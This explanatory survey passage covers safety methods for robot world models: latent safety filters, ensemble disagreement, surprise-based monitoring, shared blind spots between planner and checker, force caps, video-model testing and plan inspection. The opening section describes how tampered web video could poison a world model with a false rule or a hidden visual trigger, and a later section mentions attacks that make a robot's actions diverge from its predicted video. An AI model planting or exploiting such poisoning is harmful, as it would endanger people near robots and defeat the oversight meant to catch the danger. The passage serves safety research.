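A developer can't watch every clip in a million hours of web video, so someone could add misleading footage unnoticed. Liu and colleagues describe how tampered data could teach a world model a false rule, for example that passing very close to a person is harmless. Such data could also teach the model to make a false prediction only when a rare visual cue appears, and ordinary tests would probably not include that cue.

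If developers use the model to generate training data, as Jang and colleagues did with DreamGen, a policy could learn the false rule without ever training on the original footage. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern that weaknesses in widely used image encoders carry over to every system built on them. Several of the world action models described earlier also share one video generator, Wan2.2.

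Researchers have shown that tampered training data can change what an image generator produces, or bias a self-driving system's predictions while the data still look realistic. Each result covers part of the path from a web video to a harmful robot movement, but the complete path is still hypothetical. Records of where each clip came from would make tampering harder, but these are difficult to keep for footage from millions of strangers.

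### Reaching untested places sooner

If video pretraining reduces the robot data needed for a new setting, robots may be deployed there before anyone has tested them properly. Ye and colleagues adapted DreamZero to a new robot with 30 minutes of recordings. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot causes harm in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without any harm. At one minute per attempt, this is 50 hours, or 100 times as long as the recordings. The result would apply only to the conditions tested.

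According to the Gemini Robotics Team, testing real robots broadly enough is usually impractical, and testing them for safety is often infeasible because the tests themselves can endanger people. Li, Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that each new robot capability brings new vulnerabilities.

This risk depends on both the technology and what companies do. For now, low success rates on new tasks discourage early use. That protection will weaken as the models improve, unless safety testing also becomes faster.

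### Learned safety filters

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces it if necessary. Older filters need equations for the robot's movement and for the danger, which works for collisions but not for spilled sweets. Nakamura and colleagues instead built a filter that uses a world model's internal features (its latent space), so it can guard against any failure that a classifier can recognise in an image.

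The classifier gives each set of features z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure has happened. A second function, V, estimates whether the robot can still avoid one:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) over all possible actions }

Here z′ stands for the predicted features after an action. Suppose the robot has yanked up the closed end of an open bag. No sweets have fallen yet, so ℓ(z) = 1. But if every possible action leads to a spill, V(z′) = −1 for each one, so V(z) is −1 as well. In a simulated test, two blocks started to tip at step 14 and had fallen by step 28. The classifier detected the failure only at the end, while V was already negative at step 14.

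If V(z′) for the proposed action is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the filter switches to the action with the highest V. Nakamura and colleagues trained V and the fallback actions entirely on the world model's predictions, without further spills. The world model had learned from 1,300 robot recordings, including 150 in which the operators spilled sweets.

On the real robot, the filter reduced the number of trials with a spill from 11 to 4 out of 15, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out. It didn't hinder a second policy that already lifted the bag carefully. It also worked with bags of other colours and a black tablecloth.

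The filter failed with two bags of M&M's, which were stiffer and differed in weight. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder, pretrained on a large, varied set of photographs, recognised the new bags, but that the predictor had learned how only one kind of bag moves. Broad visual pretraining can therefore make a filter look more general than it is.

They also note that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data must include some unsafe outcomes. Such data is easy to record for spilled sweets, but researchers can't collect 150 recordings of hands being crushed.

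The safety filter in *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user show an image of what to avoid, so the constraint can change without retraining. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter that adjusts the robot's action smoothly instead of switching to a fallback at the last moment. Both of these later filters still depend on the world model's predictions.

### Uncertainty and surprise

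One way to catch a bad prediction is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. Seo and colleagues added this check to the latent safety filter, which then treats an action's result as a failure if the predictors' disagreement about it exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using recordings held out of training, so that the filter rarely flags familiar situations.

In a simulated test of the filter, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack, with 1,000 starting positions per method. The arm knocked the top block down in 41% of attempts without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware filter. In 8% of attempts with the uncertainty-aware filter, the arm neither failed nor finished. That filter also reduced failures when a real arm repeated 50 movements that had knocked over a Jenga tower.

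Disagreement reveals an error only if the predictors make different errors. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) gave a simulated car a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. All the predictors had learned the normal speed, so they predicted the same wrong position, and their disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. Berger and colleagues found the same weakness in long predictions, where the drift towards familiar states reduced disagreement while the real error grew.

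Cao and Bansal therefore measure surprise, the distance between the features the model predicted and those the encoder computes from the next image:

eₜ = ‖ zₜ (observed) − ẑₜ (predicted) ‖

The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around its next prediction, then searches within that radius for the state with the lowest V. Suppose the predicted state has V = 0.5, the threshold is 0.2, and V can fall by 0.4 for each unit of distance. If the radius is 0.2, the lowest V is 0.42 and the robot proceeds, but if the radius is 1, the lowest V is 0.1 and the filter intervenes.

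In 480 runs on a real arm, the researchers replayed movements meant to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, some of which succeeded and some of which failed. When the world model received outdated camera images, their method prevented twice as many failures as the best rival method. The calculation takes about 40 milliseconds per step, fast enough for the arm's 15 decisions a second.

The method's statistical guarantee is weak. With the settings used for the real arm, it means that in at least 75% of runs, the error will exceed the radius in no more than 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks in longer runs. It also assumes that new runs resemble those used for calibration, and it limits prediction errors rather than accidents.

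A surprise signal also comes too late if the first bad action does the damage. And if the encoder doesn't represent a danger, as can happen with heat in a camera-only system, the predicted and observed features can match perfectly and produce no surprise signal even as the danger grows.

### When the checker has the planner's blind spot

A safety checker helps most when it fails in different cases from the planner. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous action once in 100 times, and a checker misses 5% of dangerous actions. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the planner's errors, one proposal in 2,000 will be dangerous and get through. If both use features that omit the same obstacle, the checker may miss 80% of the planner's dangerous proposals. One proposal in 125 would then be dangerous and get through, 16 times as many. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues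 warn that shared data and features can cause such joint failures.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured the effect in a simulated maze where a planner steered a ball towards a goal, with a block somewhere in the way. They trained three filters to predict whether an action would make the ball touch a wall or the block. One used the planner's own features, one used features from a world model trained partly on safety labels, and one had a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They set each filter's threshold so that it would approve about 2% of dangerous actions.

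The filters were tested on 600 pairs of scenes to find out whether the block affected their output. The ball and the proposed action were identical in both scenes of a pair, but the block's position made the action safe in one and dangerous in the other.

| Features used by the filter | Dangerous actions approved | Approved when the block was the danger | Pairs judged correctly | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
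|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16% | 72% |

The block was clearly visible in the planner's input images, but the encoder's features hardly changed when the block moved. In 116 of the 600 pairs, the filter that used these features approved the action in both scenes, including the dangerous one. The filter's overall error rate still looked fine because most dangerous actions involved the walls, so a developer who checked only that rate would have missed the problem.

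The filter with a separate encoder recognised the block better than the filter using the planner's features, but it allowed more collisions. The ball hit something in about 7% of runs with the separate encoder, 4% with the planner's features and 48% with no filter. The filter using the planner's features had the fewest collisions because it stopped the ball so often that the ball missed most goals. In this test, which used one maze and one world model, the separate encoder gave a much better balance of safety and usefulness.

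Even a separate encoder can't recover what the camera never recorded. The encoder also needs examples of danger, and 17% of the recorded actions in this experiment were dangerous. Kim and colleagues suggest using extra sensors during training, such as the thermal camera, to teach the model which visible signs accompany heat. This made a robot with only an ordinary camera safer, but also more cautious. The method can work only where the danger leaves some visible sign, such as melting wax.

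### Limits on force and speed

A robot's motor controller can cap its force and speed regardless of what the neural network commands. The 10-kilogram robot arm would have to slow from 0.5 to about 0.22 metres per second to carry no more kinetic energy than the person's forearm in the earlier example. The cap protects the child even if the planner and the checker both miss the collision, so it is the defence least affected by blind spots they share.

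But the cap helps only with harms that need force or speed. A slow, gentle robot can still overheat wax or pour hot coffee over someone's hand. A very low cap also stops the robot from lifting a full pot. Engineers have to set the limits using what they know about the robot's body, and the software needs a safe response when the robot reaches one. Braking worked for the ball in the maze, but a robot that stops suddenly while holding a full cup may spill it.

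### Testing a policy inside a video model

Developers can also test a policy in a video model that simulates the world. The Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned Veo 2 on robot recordings so that it predicts what a two-armed robot's four cameras will show after a given movement. The policy receives these generated images and chooses its next movement, and this cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot completed the task.

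The team compared the video model's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, using eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy. The model ranked the versions accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt performance most, followed by new backgrounds, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates.

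The team used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of the robot's table, then used a video model to generate videos of the robot acting in those scenes. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot made the same mistakes. This is good evidence that a video model can be used to find some real dangers without putting anyone at risk.

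Testing only scenes that looked dangerous in the generated videos doesn't show how many dangers the video model misses. To measure that, testers would also have to try scenes that looked safe. Veo 2 struggles with contact between small objects and sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere. Its eight-second videos are also too short to show some accidents, such as a towel left on a stove catching fire.

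The policies in these tests are VLAs built on a different pretrained network from Veo, so the tests are somewhat independent of the policies. If developers tested a world action model inside the video generator it was built on, the two would be more likely to share errors. For example, if both had learned that objects rise when the fingers only touch them, the policy could pass the test with a grasp that would drop a real glass.

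### Does prediction also make robots safer?

There are good reasons to think this way of building robots improves safety. A robot that predicts the results of its actions can reject a bad one without trying it, while a robot that learns by trial and error has to make some of its mistakes in the real world. The latent safety filter learned its fallback actions entirely from predictions. Web video may also contain accidents that no laboratory would stage, which could help a model recognise such accidents if developers keep them in the data.

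In *Embodied AI Agents*, Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) present Meta's view that a world model should be at the core of an agent's planning. They suggest that models like JEPA may be more trustworthy than models that generate words or pixels. This is still a proposal, and the experiments described here show that much depends on which information a model's features retain.

### Can people inspect the plan?

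People can check a generated video before the robot moves. If the video shows a knife passing close to someone's hand, a supervisor can stop the robot without knowing anything about neural networks. People can also use videos to explain failures. The Gemini Robotics Team noticed that policies often reached for a familiar object instead of the unfamiliar one named in the instruction, such as a banana instead of a pink brush.

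A model's predicted video helps people anticipate a robot's actions only if the robot does what the video shows. DreamZero's movements closely matched its predicted videos, but a policy that Mishra and colleagues tested sometimes followed a memorised path instead. Liu and colleagues also warn of attacks that make the commanded action differ from the predicted future. A developer would have to measure how closely each robot's actions match its predicted video, and do so again in unfamiliar settings.

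A faithful plan can still be physically wrong, and people may not notice. Even the human judges in the physics tests described earlier often disagreed about which of two videos was better.

Supervisors also can't approve new plans as fast as DreamZero makes them. UniPi makes a single video for the whole task, which leaves time to inspect it, but the robot then can't react to surprises. People could approve a rough plan in advance and let software make the fast corrections, but those corrections would need their own safety check.

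Plans in feature space are harder to read because they are hundreds of thousands of unlabeled numbers. A decoder, like the one Assran and colleagues trained for V-JEPA 2-AC, can turn them back into pictures. Cao and Bansal used a decoder to show why their filter had intervened. The ordinary prediction looked safe, but the decoded worst case showed a vase tipping over.

A decoder can show only what the features contain. If the features omit a block, the decoder has to leave it out or guess where it is, and the picture may look sharp either way. Comparing pairs of scenes, as in the maze test, is a better way to find such gaps, though testers have to know which object to move. People can therefore partly read feature-space plans, but a clear decoded picture is weak evidence that nothing dangerous is missing.

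### Constraints on imagined outcomes

Yann LeCun, who proposed JEPA, argues that AI systems should be "objective-driven". Such a system doesn't simply output an action it has learned to imitate. It searches for actions whose predicted results meet a task objective while also satisfying guardrails that its designers have built in. In a simple version, the planner minimises

total cost = task cost(predicted result) + guardrail cost(predicted result)

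Suppose the shortest path to a cup has a task cost of 1 but passes through someone's hand, which adds a guardrail cost of 10. A detour has a task cost of 3 and no guardrail cost, so the planner takes it. The rule is explicit, and engineers can test or change it without retraining the world model. A policy that only imitates people might not learn the same rule, and if it did, the rule would be spread across billions of weights.

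V-JEPA 2-AC searches over possible actions but lacks the guardrails in LeCun's proposal. Its energy function measures only the distance to the goal image, so it has no separate penalty for hitting a hand on the way. The latent safety filter is closer to the proposal because it rejects actions based on their predicted results, though it didn't prevent every spill.

For the guardrail to work, the model has to predict where the hand will be, and the cost function has to detect the contact in the predicted features. If either fails, the dangerous path gets a cost of 1 and the planner chooses it over the detour. Searching for low-cost paths can even favour such errors. V-JEPA 2-AC also usually plans only one step ahead, and Liu and colleagues point out that a series of steps that are each safe can still lead to an accident.

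DreamZero doesn't compare candidate actions, so a guardrail objective would have no alternatives to rank. A separate filter could still reject its action, but the filter would need features that represent the danger, and the robot would need a safe fallback.
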